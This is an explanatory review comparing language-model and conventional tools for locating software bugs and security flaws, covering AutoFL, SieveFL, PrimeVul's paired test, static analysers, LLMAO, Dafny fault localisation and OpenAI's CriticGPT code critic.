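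AutoFL's confidence is the highest score, here 0.6. With GPT-3.5, the rank correlation between confidence and whether the first suggestion was right was 0.57 on Defects4J and 0.52 on BugsInPy, a collection of real Python bugs, where 0 would mean no relation. Confidence is therefore a reasonable guide to which suggestions to check first, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance of being right, because several runs of the same model can repeat the same mistake. A run that crashes adds nothing to any score, so low confidence can also mean that some runs crashed, not that they disagreed.

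### AutoFL's results

The first version used a single run of GPT-3.5 on 357 Defects4J bugs. In the table, DStar is another spectrum-based formula, and Metallaxis is a mutation-based method.

| Method | Faulty method ranked first, of 357 |
|---|---|
| AutoFL with GPT-3.5 | 107 (30%) |
| DStar | 95 (27%) |
| Ochiai | 92 (26%) |
| Metallaxis | 83 (23%) |
| GPT-3.5 with the test and error only | 61 (17%) |

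The last row shows GPT-3.5's result without seeing any of the project's code. Some of its 61 successes are unsurprising, because the faulty method's name is often in the test or the trace, but others could come from memory. Kang and colleagues argue that AutoFL can't be relying on memory alone, since the same model did much better when it could read the code. That is reasonable, but reading the code could also help a model recognise a bug from its training data.

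The 2024 version combined five runs of GPT-3.5 or two of GPT-4 on 353 bugs from Defects4J and 445 from BugsInPy. On Defects4J, GPT-3.5 again beat the spectrum-based methods at Top-1 but fell behind them at Top-3 and Top-5. GPT-4 beat those methods at every cut-off up to five, and a single GPT-4 run could do better than five GPT-3.5 runs. AutoFL with GPT-3.5 also beat SmartFL on the 222 bugs where the researchers could compare them.

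On BugsInPy, AutoFL with GPT-3.5 ranked a faulty method first for 2.7 times as many bugs as Ochiai did, and AutoFL with GPT-4 did so for 3.3 times as many. AutoFL's lead over Ochiai looks larger here than on Defects4J mainly because Ochiai does much worse on the Python bugs; AutoFL performed about equally well on both collections.

GPT-4's better results took longer to produce. Its two runs took about five minutes per Defects4J bug, compared with a minute and a half for five runs of GPT-3.5 and just under two minutes for a spectrum-based tool.

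### Why method and line scores can't be compared

AutoFL's 30% and GPT-4's 34% in the study by Wu and colleagues come from very different tasks. AutoFL's score is method-level, so a suggestion counts as right if it names a faulty method. GPT-4's score is line-level, so it had to name a faulty line, but Wu and colleagues had already given it the faulty function.

*You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) shows how much a tool's score depends on whether it has to find the faulty file, method or line. In the paper's tests on 395 Defects4J bugs, Ochiai ranked a faulty file first for 173 bugs, a faulty method first for 102 and a faulty line first for 45.

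No fixed factor converts a method-level score into a line-level score. A tool that names the right method for 40% of bugs, and then the right line in half of those methods, has a line-level score of 20%. But finding the line is much easier in a method of three lines than in one of three hundred, and bugs whose method is easy to find may also have lines that are easy to find.

Line-level and method-level scoring also treat missing code differently. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, examined the official fixes for 854 Defects4J bugs. In 29% of them, the fix only adds lines, so no existing line is wrong, but only 3% of the fixes leave every existing method unchanged. Most bugs caused by missing code, like those that GPT-4 missed and SmartFL found, can therefore still be sensibly assigned to an existing method.

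Line-level scores also depend more on which fix the grader uses. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the same model had repaired the same Defects4J bug more than once, under different conditions. The repairs changed different lines in 45% of those cases and different files in 10%.

### Were the explanations any good?

Kang and colleagues rated 300 of GPT-3.5's explanations by hand, five for each of 60 Defects4J bugs. Only 20% accurately described the cause of the bug, and 8% correctly described how to fix it. Of the 300, 26% contained at least one wrong statement. The most common kind, 43% according to the published table, were explanations the researchers call "bland", which described the test and the code it ran without analysing the bug. In another 16% of cases, GPT-3.5 produced no explanation.

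At least one of the five explanations was accurate for 57% of the bugs, but a developer would still have to work out which one. Confidence helps a little, since explanations were accurate 34% of the time for bugs with a confidence of at least 0.75 and 10% for those below 0.25. However, the high-confidence group contains only seven bugs, and its explanations included wrong statements slightly more often.

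For 26 bugs, no explanation was accurate. In 14 of these, the test relied on the project's own helper functions, and GPT-3.5 used most of its calls to read the helpers instead of the code under test. In six others, the test executed too many classes and methods to inspect in ten calls. Very long methods caused three failures, and faulty reasoning caused the other three. GPT-4 correctly explained three of the six bugs in these last two groups, so a better model helps with some failures, but most occurred because the right code was hard to reach.

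The researchers also asked 16 professional developers to fix two bugs each in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, giving them ten explanations per bug. Twelve said they would want explanations from a localisation tool. Four found it confusing when an explanation suggested changing the test, and seven read the explanations from top to bottom without using the ranking. No one worked without AutoFL, so the study can't show whether AutoFL made debugging faster.

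### SieveFL: discarding methods before the model reads them

AutoFL lets the model decide what to read, and a few bad choices can use up its ten calls. *SieveFL* (Farzandway and Ghassemi, 2026) leaves less to the model's judgement by discarding most of the project and then having the model check every remaining method.

The model first reads the failing test and its error output, and writes a description of the functionality that is probably faulty. A small text-matching model compares this description with every method in the project, and SieveFL keeps the files containing the ten closest matches. It then runs the failing test again to record which code it executes, and scores each method $m$ in those files:

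$$s(m) = 0.6\,\rho(m) + 0.4\,\sigma(m)$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the method's branches (the alternative paths at each condition) that the test executed, and $\sigma$ is the similarity between the method and the description. SieveFL discards methods that score below 0.05. The language model then judges separately whether each remaining method is suspicious, and ranks the suspicious ones together.

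Farzandway and Ghassemi describe the filter as removing every method that the test didn't execute, but their formula keeps a method with no recorded coverage if its similarity is at least 0.125. Including the similarity term reduced the number of bugs for which the filter discarded a faulty method from 73 to 31, out of 377. A long faulty method can have a coverage score close to zero if the test takes only a few of its many branches.

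The researchers tested SieveFL on 395 Defects4J bugs with Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model that runs on an ordinary workstation. They took the other tools' results from earlier publications. GRACE is a neural network trained on known bugs, including other bugs from the same project. AgentFL, an earlier system, has a language model analyze the failure, navigate the code and confirm the fault in separate steps, according to *Fault Localization from the Semantic Code Search Perspective* (2024).

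| Bugs with a faulty method found, of 395 | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 192 (49%) | 260 | 294 (74%) |
| SieveFL | 165 (42%) | 190 | 196 (50%) |
| SieveFL without the coverage filter | 165 (42%) | 181 | 187 (47%) |
| AgentFL | 157 (40%) | 183 | 187 (47%) |
| Ochiai | 80 (20%) | 165 | 196 (50%) |

SieveFL ranked a faulty method first for twice as many bugs as Ochiai, but the two found equally many within their first five suggestions. When GPT-4 ranked lines, its lead over the test-based tools disappeared in a similar way. SieveFL's lead of eight bugs over AgentFL is too small to mean much, because differences in set-up alone can change a result by more than that. Ochiai's method-level score on 395 Defects4J bugs, for example, is 80 here and 102 in the 2018 study.

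The coverage filter saved work without improving the first suggestion. It cut the average number of methods the model had to judge from 399 to 187 per bug, and roughly halved the amount of text the model read and wrote. The more serious weakness is that, on average, only 63% of the faulty methods were still among the candidates when the model started judging, so it had no chance of choosing the rest. The filter discarded a faulty method for 31 bugs, too few to explain so large a loss. Most of the missing methods were probably in files that SieveFL had already dropped, although the researchers report that this earlier step keeps the right file for over 90% of bugs.

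### Searching from a bug report

Sepidband and colleagues' system, RGFL, comes closer to pure reading, because it starts from a written bug report and doesn't run a test to find the fault. A language model explains what each candidate file does and how it could cause the reported problem, then does the same for each function or class. RGFL uses these explanations to rank the candidates.

One bug report for the astronomy library Astropy described tables that ignored the user's number formats when exported as web pages. Agentless, an existing repair system, picked two functions that handle web-page output but don't cause the problem. RGFL picked the function that writes the table, after the model found that it bypassed the usual formatting code, and the official fix changed that same function.

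On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks taken from real bug reports on GitHub, RGFL ranked a correct file first 85% of the time, compared with 71% for the baseline. Within its top three files, it identified exactly the right functions or classes 69% of the time, up from 36%. A model with a bug report can therefore often narrow down where the bug is in a large project without running the code.

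### Do repair agents still need a localisation tool?

By 2026, programmers could give a bug to an agent that searches the project, edits the code and runs the tests. Shi and colleagues asked whether such an agent does better when it starts with a list of suspicious locations. They tested AutoFL, SoapFL (a later name for AgentFL) and FlexFL on the 854 Defects4J bugs. They also used SWE-bench Verified to test three tools that work from bug reports. Three low-cost models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-v4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, each used the tools to list suspicious locations and then tried to repair the bugs. Each model also tried to repair every bug without a list, bringing the total to 16,248 repair attempts.

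AutoFL was much more accurate with newer models. It ranked a faulty method first for 63% of the bugs with GPT-5.6 Luna and 69% with DeepSeek-v4 Flash, compared with 30% for a single run of GPT-3.5 in 2023. The collection of bugs has grown since then, and the researchers gave AutoFL somewhat different functions, so the model may not account for the whole gain. Newer models are also more likely to have seen these bugs in training.

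Better localisation didn't lead to more repairs. Across the 18 combinations of tool and model, the share of bugs repaired changed by between −4.5 and +0.4 percentage points, and it fell in 17 of them. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The 17 falls are weaker evidence of a pattern than they seem, because the three tools in each group are compared with the same set of attempts made without a list. If those attempts were lucky, all three tools would look harmful.

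The results for AutoFL with GPT-5.6 Luna suggest why the lists were of so little use:

| AutoFL's list | Bugs | Repaired without the list | Repaired with the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty method first | 538 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Faulty method lower down | 98 | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| No faulty method | 216 | 63.0% | 62.5% |

AutoFL was best at localising the bugs that the agent was already most likely to repair. Agents could also find the right area without a list. In 89% to 99% of these attempts, depending on the model and collection, they opened a file that the official fix changes. The lists only got them there sooner, by 0.1 to 2 steps on average.

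Lists containing only wrong files did more harm to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite than to the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna. AutoFL gave Luna such a list for 139 bugs, and the agent started in one of the suggested files for 92 of these bugs. It later reached a correct file for 84 of the 92 (91%). Flash Lite did so for only 55 of 158 (35%).

The lists didn't usually reduce total token use either. It rose in 13 of the 18 combinations. With AutoFL's list, GPT-5.6 Luna used 14.5% fewer tokens on the repair, but producing the list took at least as many tokens as it saved.

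The researchers tested how much perfect localisation would help by giving GPT-5.6 Luna correct information from the official fixes. They also had an agent rewrite the bug reports to remove clues about where the fault was.

| Information given to the agent | Repaired, original reports | Repaired, reports without location clues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 68.4% |
| Correct file | 74.2% | 72.4% |
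| Correct function or class | 76.2% | 73.0% |
| Cause of the bug | 77.8% | 75.4% |
| Function or class, and cause | 80.0% | 81.4% |

Correct locations helped more when the bug report contained no clues. A description of the cause helped more than the location, but an agent that could see the official fix wrote these descriptions, and some may hint at the repair despite instructions not to. The cause lost its advantage over the location on 221 harder bugs from another collection, SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change nearly four files on average. There, giving the correct function or class raised the repair rate from 50.2% to 53.8%, and describing the cause raised it to 52.9%.

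AutoFL asks the model to explain the cause of a bug before giving its location, but Shi and colleagues passed only the list of locations to the repair agent. GPT-3.5's explanations were rarely accurate enough to be worth passing on. Explanations from a 2026 model might be accurate enough, but the experiment didn't test them.

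## Security flaws: GPT-4 beside static analysers and verifiers

Static analysers and verifiers check code without running it, unlike most of the tools compared with GPT-4 so far, so they are the closest conventional equivalents to a model that reads code. Programmers often use them to look for security flaws, or vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could use to crash a program, take control of it or read private data. A common one in C is writing past the end of an array.

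Security flaws should be well suited to detection from code alone, because no program should write outside its own memory, whatever its purpose. But a single function may not be enough to tell whether there is a flaw. A function that copies text without checking its length is safe if every caller has already checked it, and reading the function alone doesn't reveal whether they have.

### PrimeVul's test with pairs

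In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built a collection of flawed and sound functions called PrimeVul because they distrusted the existing collections. In six of the seven they considered, only 24% to 60% of the functions labelled as flawed were flawed. Most of these collections label every function changed by a security fix as flawed, although such fixes often tidy up harmless code too. PrimeVul labels a function as flawed only if the fix changed no other function, or if the public description of the flaw points to it. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The collection has 6,968 flawed functions and 228,800 sound ones.

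In the paired test, the model judges a flawed function and its repaired version, which share at least 80% of their text. It gets credit only if it calls the first flawed and the second sound. This tests fault detection, since the model doesn't have to name the faulty line.

| Share of pairs | GPT-3.5, two examples in the prompt | GPT-4, two examples | GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | Random guesses |
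|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts right | 5.7% | 5.1% | 12.9% | 22.7% |
| Both functions called flawed | 13.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% | 26.2% |
| Both functions called sound | 77.8% | 21.5% | 24.5% | 26.4% |
| Both verdicts wrong | 2.7% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 24.6% |

Tossing a coin for each function gets 25% of pairs right on average. The 22.7% in the table seems to come from a single round of such guesses. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got only about half as many pairs right as coin tossing.

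GPT-4 scored worse than coin tosses would because the two functions in each pair were nearly identical and it usually gave both the same verdict, which can never score. Two coin tosses differ half the time, but with step-by-step reasoning GPT-4's verdicts differed in only 120 of the 564 pairs. It had 73 of those the right way round and 47 the wrong way round, so it had a slight ability to tell flawed code from repaired code. Across all the pairs, it flagged 67% of the flawed functions and 63% of the repaired ones.

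GPT-3.5 made the opposite error and classified most functions as free of flaws. On the students' C functions, GPT-4 also reported far more bugs in correct code than GPT-3.5 did.

Tests without pairs can hide this problem. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are true) with recall (the share of flaws found). *AEGIS* (2026) points out that calling every function flawed earns an F1 of 0.67 when half of them are. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a real case very close to this, in which GPT-4o earned an F1 of 0.66 on another paired collection but got both verdicts right in only 1% of pairs.

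Ding and colleagues admit that testing a model on single functions "may be asking an impossible question", because whether a function is vulnerable can depend on code elsewhere. Some of GPT-4's failures are therefore probably due to the test, and a human expert shown only the same function might fail too.

### Overlooked safety checks

In *To Err is Machine* (2024), Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues got a similar result with 386 other pairs, from the one older collection that Ding and colleagues had found accurate. GPT-4 Turbo couldn't tell the two versions apart in 67% of pairs. It got both verdicts right in 19% and both wrong in 14%. None of the 14 models tested did much better than guessing. They also did poorly on simple examples averaging 25 lines, so the length of real code can't be the whole explanation.

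The researchers read 300 answers in which one of the 14 models had reported a flaw, and found no errors in 44% of them. By far the most common error was to overlook or misread a safety check, such as a line that stops the function if a pointer is null or a position lies beyond the end of an array. The models got such checks wrong in 80 of the 159 answers that dealt with them. StarChat, for example, warned about a null pointer that the function had handled three lines earlier. The models misunderstood arithmetic, text and pointer operations much less often, in 6% to 10% of the answers that discussed them.

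This helps explain the results on pairs. A security fix often consists of adding a check, and a model that overlooks the check will give the repaired function the same verdict as the flawed one. The sample is less useful for explaining why models miss flaws, because it leaves out every answer in which the model found no flaw.

At least one of the grades is doubtful. GPT-4 warned that a calculation in one repaired function could produce a number too big for a 32-bit integer, and the researchers marked this as a false alarm. They seem to have dropped a leading digit when they calculated the maximum, which is 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, or about 8.6 billion. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold only about 4.3 billion, so GPT-4's warning may have been right, depending on the number types used in the rest of the program.

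Static analysers recognise null checks easily, so Steenhoek and colleagues used one to add notes to the prompt marking each check and each use of a pointer. With these notes, three of the models made 15% to 70% fewer errors about checks. Those models still missed 23% to 67% of the checks, and they became hardly any better at deciding whether the code was flawed. The researchers suspect that the models then failed at the next step, working out how the values of different variables are related.

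### Language models and static analysers on the same code

Static analysers also raise many false alarms. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five analysers on 112 known memory bugs in C and C++. The best was CodeQL, which searches code using queries that describe dangerous patterns. It found 31 of the bugs, but only 0.24% of its reports matched a known bug. Some of the other reports may have been real, unrecorded bugs, but a programmer would have had to read hundreds of reports for each known bug.

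*Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compares the language models GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 with the widely used analysers SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code. The models had F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80, and the analysers scored 0.26, 0.39 and 0.55. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of false alarms of the six, and all three models tended to give the wrong line or column for a flaw.

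An F1 score doesn't show how much of a tool's error comes from missed flaws and how much from false alarms. *Exploring Automated Vulnerability Identification in JavaScript Code Using Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two parts separately for short pieces of JavaScript:

| Tool | Kind | Flaws identified (recall) | Reports that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer | Static analyser | 0% | 0% |
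| NodeJSScan | Static analyser | 0.8% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Language model | 8% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Language model | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language model | 34% | 43% |

The comparison was unfair to the analysers, which are designed to follow data through a whole project but had only fragments here. The language models could still use what was visible in a fragment, but more than half of their reports were wrong. These wrong reports probably named the wrong kind of flaw rather than flagging sound code. Bearer identified nothing and had an accuracy of exactly zero. It would have scored above zero if any of the fragments had been sound, so apparently all of them contained flaws.

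The analyser Semgrep did much better on code that suited it. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a system in which Semgrep searches 2,740 Java test cases and a language model then reviews each finding. The review removed 88.6% of the false alarms, lowered recall by 3.1% and raised F1 from 0.784 to 0.909. Those figures imply that Semgrep alone found about 90% of the flaws and that about 30% of its reports were false. After the review, the system found about 87% of the flaws, and about 5% of its reports were false. The test cases have been public for years, so the model may have been trained on them.

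### How their mistakes differ

*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 static analysers, two verifiers and ten language models on 250 short C programs written by security experts. The programs cover 25 kinds of flaw. For each kind, six programs contain the flaw and four don't.

One of the verifiers, ESBMC, translates a program into logical formulas and searches for an input that would break a rule, such as staying within the bounds of an array. It raised few false alarms because it reports a flaw only when it has found such an input. But it missed flaws that break no such rule, such as weak encryption or a database command that includes whatever text a user types. Static analysers can have rules for those flaws, but they raised many false alarms.

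Language models did very well on these programs, which average 42 lines. As the code got longer, they became less accurate and reported more flaws that didn't exist. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms, because it awarded five points for each flaw found and deducted one for each false alarm. Under that rule, reporting a suspected flaw raises the expected score whenever the chance that it is real is more than 1 in 6.

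The false alarms also have different causes. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), one project contained a stand-in for a database that only looked like code for building database commands. Language models reported a database vulnerability there in all 25 runs, a typical failure of pattern recognition. The study can't show whether Snyk's own analyser is better overall, because the researchers used that analyser's findings as the answer key, so it scores 100% by definition.

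A static analyser repeats a mistake wherever the same code pattern appears, so an engineer can often fix it by correcting the rule. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements for Java* (2026) reports that rewritten queries removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept 7 of 8 true findings. Anyone can inspect and reuse those queries. A language model has no such rule to rewrite, although a better prompt may help.

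### LLMAO: a model trained to mark faulty lines

The paired test measures verdicts on whole functions, but a programmer also needs to know which line to look at. In *Large Language Models for Test-Free Fault Localization*, Yang, Le Goues and colleagues (2023) trained a model, LLMAO, to mark faulty lines without using tests. LLMAO builds on CodeGen, an open model much smaller than GPT-4 is thought to be.

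CodeGen processes code from left to right, so its representation of line 5 can't include information from line 7. This makes bugs harder to find, since a line may be wrong only because of later code. LLMAO takes CodeGen's representations at the end of each line and passes them through two extra layers that combine information from the lines before and after. It then gives each line a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be faulty. The researchers trained only the parts they added to CodeGen, so a few hundred bugs were enough for training.

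On 395 bugs from Defects4J, LLMAO ranked a faulty line first for 88 (22%) and in the top five for 183 (46%). Ochiai ranked a faulty line in the top five for 99. A version of LLMAO trained from scratch on the same bugs ranked a faulty line first for only five, so nearly all of LLMAO's ability came from CodeGen. Without further training, LLMAO also ranked a faulty line first for 72 of 226 bugs (32%) from a later version of Defects4J.

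The comparison with Ochiai probably makes LLMAO look better than it is. The model can process only 128 lines at a time, and the researchers cut longer files into sections chosen to include the faulty lines. If they did this for testing as well as training, as their description suggests, LLMAO had far fewer lines to search. They also chose the version of the model that did best on the held-out bugs, which would raise its score on those bugs.

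LLMAO scored even higher on security flaws in C code from the Devign collection, ranking a faulty line first for 28% of 5,260 labelled flaws and in the top five for 60%. But Devign's labels were the least accurate of those Ding and colleagues checked, and only 24% of the functions they sampled from its flawed group were actually flawed. LLMAO had therefore largely learned to predict which lines a programmer would later change, and many of those changes had nothing to do with security.

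### Dafny: code that contains its own specification

Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes a formal specification alongside the code. For example, it might require a function to return `x` whenever `x` is positive. The verifier then tries to prove that the code meets the specification. If it fails, it reports which condition the code might violate, but usually not which line is wrong.

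*Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of finding the faulty line in 500 programs with seeded faults, averaging 88 lines each. Its main method, CNTM, uses counterexamples, which are inputs and paths through the code that would break the specification. Dafny normally supplies one for each failed condition. CNTM blocks the branch that led to it and reruns the verifier to get another, repeating this until none are left. It ranks lines first by how many failing paths they are on, then by how deeply they are nested in conditions and loops.

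The language model was Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model. In the basic version, it received only the numbered code. This is an unusually favourable form of the code-only setting, because the code includes an exact specification.

| Share of 500 faults | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, code only | 58% | 65% | 68% |
| Language model with the verifier's error message | 37% | 48% | 50% |
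| Language model with error message and CNTM's ranking | 46% | 72% | 76% |
| CNTM (counterexamples) | 43% | 71% | 78% |
| Random lines from the failing function | 6% | 22% | 35% |

The model led on the first guess and fell behind by the fifth, as GPT-4 did against test-based tools on Java. The prompt's instruction to prefer shorter lists may be part of the reason here. For 27% of the faults, the model's list didn't include the faulty line.

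The two methods often succeeded on different faults. In 141 programs only the model ranked the faulty line first, and in 67 only CNTM did. A programmer who checked the first suggestion from each would find the fault in about 71% of the programs. Putting CNTM's ranking into the prompt gave a Top-1 score far below 71%, so the model made poor use of the ranking.

Giving the model Dafny's error message lowered its Top-1 score by 21 percentage points, although error logs had helped GPT-4 a lot on Java bugs. Unlike those logs, Dafny's message contains nothing from a run of the program. It mainly identifies the condition that the verifier couldn't prove, and the model often answered with the line containing that condition. That answer was always wrong, because the line is part of the specification, which was correct in every program.

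The results may not hold for ordinary Dafny bugs. A tool introduced the faults by making small edits, such as swapping one variable for another, and the original programs come from a public collection. A model that had seen an original in training might notice the changed line without using the specification.

### Finding flaws in 2026

Current models do better on PrimeVul's pairs but are still far from solving the test. Pinzger and colleagues gave four recent models tools to search the whole project, which addresses the complaint that a single function doesn't provide enough context. One agent lists statements that an attacker might be able to exploit. A second examines the code around each statement and confirms it, rules it out or marks it uncertain. With Claude Opus 5.5, the system got both verdicts right in 42.0% of 200 pairs. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison is 33.8%,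 from a system built on GPT-4o.

They don't count a reported 64%, because that system had part of the answer in advance. It prepared a description of correct behaviour using both functions in the pair and the public account of the flaw.

False alarms are still the main difficulty. Depending on the model, the system confirmed an exploitable statement, with an acceptable explanation, in 26% to 73% of the flawed functions. It also confirmed at least one statement in 23% to 61% of the repaired functions. Even in the most precise configuration, only 31.5% of the confirmed statements were right. The researchers counted every report on a repaired function as false, but some may describe other real flaws. When Claude models reviewed patches, most of the apparent false alarms turned out to describe real flaws.

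Pinzger and colleagues also had to decide which line was faulty. In 113 of the 200 flawed functions, the official fix left every exploitable statement unchanged, often because it added a check in front of them. They marked the exploitable statements as the right answer, whereas LLMAO learned from the lines that a fix had changed, so a system could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

Evidence from working software is more favourable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public record on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found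 many of the same flaws with the same spending.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious.

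Epoch AI attributes the lower number of false alarms partly to the model's skill at showing that a suspected flaw can be exploited. This goes beyond reading code because it involves running the program. It may also explain why models can find flaws in heavily tested software while a strong model still fails on more than half of PrimeVul's pairs. The paired test requires a verdict on every function without running it, whereas someone searching a real project can ignore the doubtful cases and test the promising ones before reporting them.

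## Bugs in code written by ChatGPT: a GPT-4 model trained as a critic

People wrote nearly all the faulty programs described so far. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI looked for bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review that code, rather than relying on prompting alone.

OpenAI wanted such a reviewer to help train ChatGPT. It does this training partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare several answers to the same request. A separate reward model learns to predict which answers the raters prefer, and the training pushes ChatGPT towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters overlook a bug, the training can reward faulty code. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI explains that this gets harder to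 prevent as ChatGPT improves, because its remaining mistakes are subtler.

One experiment suggests how much raters miss. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this gap is probably due to CriticGPT picking out worse answers, rather than its critiques helping people see the errors.

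### How OpenAI trained the critic

CriticGPT receives a user's request and ChatGPT's answer, then writes a critique that quotes parts of the answer and comments on each. It doesn't run anything, so this is the code-only setting, and the request serves as an informal specification.

For most of the training data, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs. In one example, a function should return a list of `n` separate empty lists:

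```
return [[] for _ in range(n)]   # ChatGPT's version
return [[]] * n                 # with the inserted bug
```

The second version puts the same list in all `n` places, so an item added to one appears in all of them. The two results look identical when printed, and a test that only compared them would pass.

The contractor then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked contractors to run an existing critic on each bug three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this requirement, but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

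Next, the same contractor compared four critiques of the code, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on overall quality and on several other questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any other serious problem, contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or invented a problem. Inserting a bug gave the contractor at least one thing to look for in every critique. On unmodified code, raters agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on comparisons from unmodified code did much worse.

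A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The researchers roughly extrapolated that, on inserted bugs, this training helped about as much as using 30 times more computation in GPT-4's original training would have.

### Catching more bugs or inventing fewer

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. After reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT was cautious. Its claims were right more often than ChatGPT's, but its critiques could be less complete on naturally occurring bugs.

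The researchers therefore added a search when CriticGPT writes its answer. The search forces the model to quote further passages and comment on them, which produces critiques of different lengths. It samples 28 times for each answer and keeps the critique $c$ with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda\, h(c)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for each passage. Suppose a short critique quotes two passages and has a reward model score of 1.0, while a long one quotes five and scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6.

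OpenAI can change this bonus without retraining the model. The researchers don't know which setting would produce the best training data for ChatGPT, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each setting. In most of their results, CriticGPT used a middle setting and quoted four passages on average.

### Results on inserted and natural bugs

The researchers used two sets of faulty answers. One contained inserted bugs held back from training, and the other ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier rater had noticed and described.

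The researchers compared the models with contractors from the pool that rates ChatGPT's answers. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and consult manuals, which neither model could do. Other contractors then graded the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more than the human reviewers, and CriticGPT caught the most. Graders preferred its critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The preferences were weaker on natural bugs:

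| Comparison on natural bugs | How often graders preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | 62.8% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

CriticGPT beat the human reviewers and ChatGPT by the same margin, so ChatGPT's critiques were probably about as good as the human ones here. OpenAI's announcement says of the middle row that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not how many more bugs people found.

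Human reviewers invented far fewer problems than either model, and CriticGPT invented substantially fewer than ChatGPT. People working with CriticGPT invented more than human reviewers alone but fewer than CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues chart these rates without giving exact figures, and concede that CriticGPT's rate is "still quite high".

People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own, with fewer invented problems. They started from its critique and mostly kept or deleted its comments, seldom adding their own, so they mainly filtered out false claims.

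CriticGPT's reviews could mix a serious finding with weak ones. ChatGPT had written a function that was meant to open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that files in a folder such as `/safedir2` would pass the check, and that a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) could also bypass it. Its suggested replacement fixes the first problem but not the second, because the code doesn't check where a link leads. CriticGPT also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. The researchers acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the other issues.

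They also trained separate models to give only a yes-or-no verdict on whether someone had inserted a bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. So one model can fail to detect a bug that a closely related model identifies.

### How well the comparison holds up

CriticGPT had an advantage on inserted bugs because it had trained on bugs made the same way. The contractors who inserted them knew that others would judge their bugs and that the goal was to get them past a critic, so they had reason to look for unusual mistakes. The inserted bugs were harder for people to spot than the ones ChatGPT made naturally, and more severe on average. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had taught CriticGPT not to mention several types of error that contractors rarely inserted.

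The natural bugs are more realistic, but raters had already noticed all of them. That should favour the human reviewers, which makes CriticGPT's lead more impressive. It also means the set excludes bugs that raters missed, which were a reason for OpenAI to build a critic.

Both sets contained only faulty answers, so they don't show how often CriticGPT would report a bug in a correct program. On the short C functions, such false reports were the main weakness of GPT-4 without this training.

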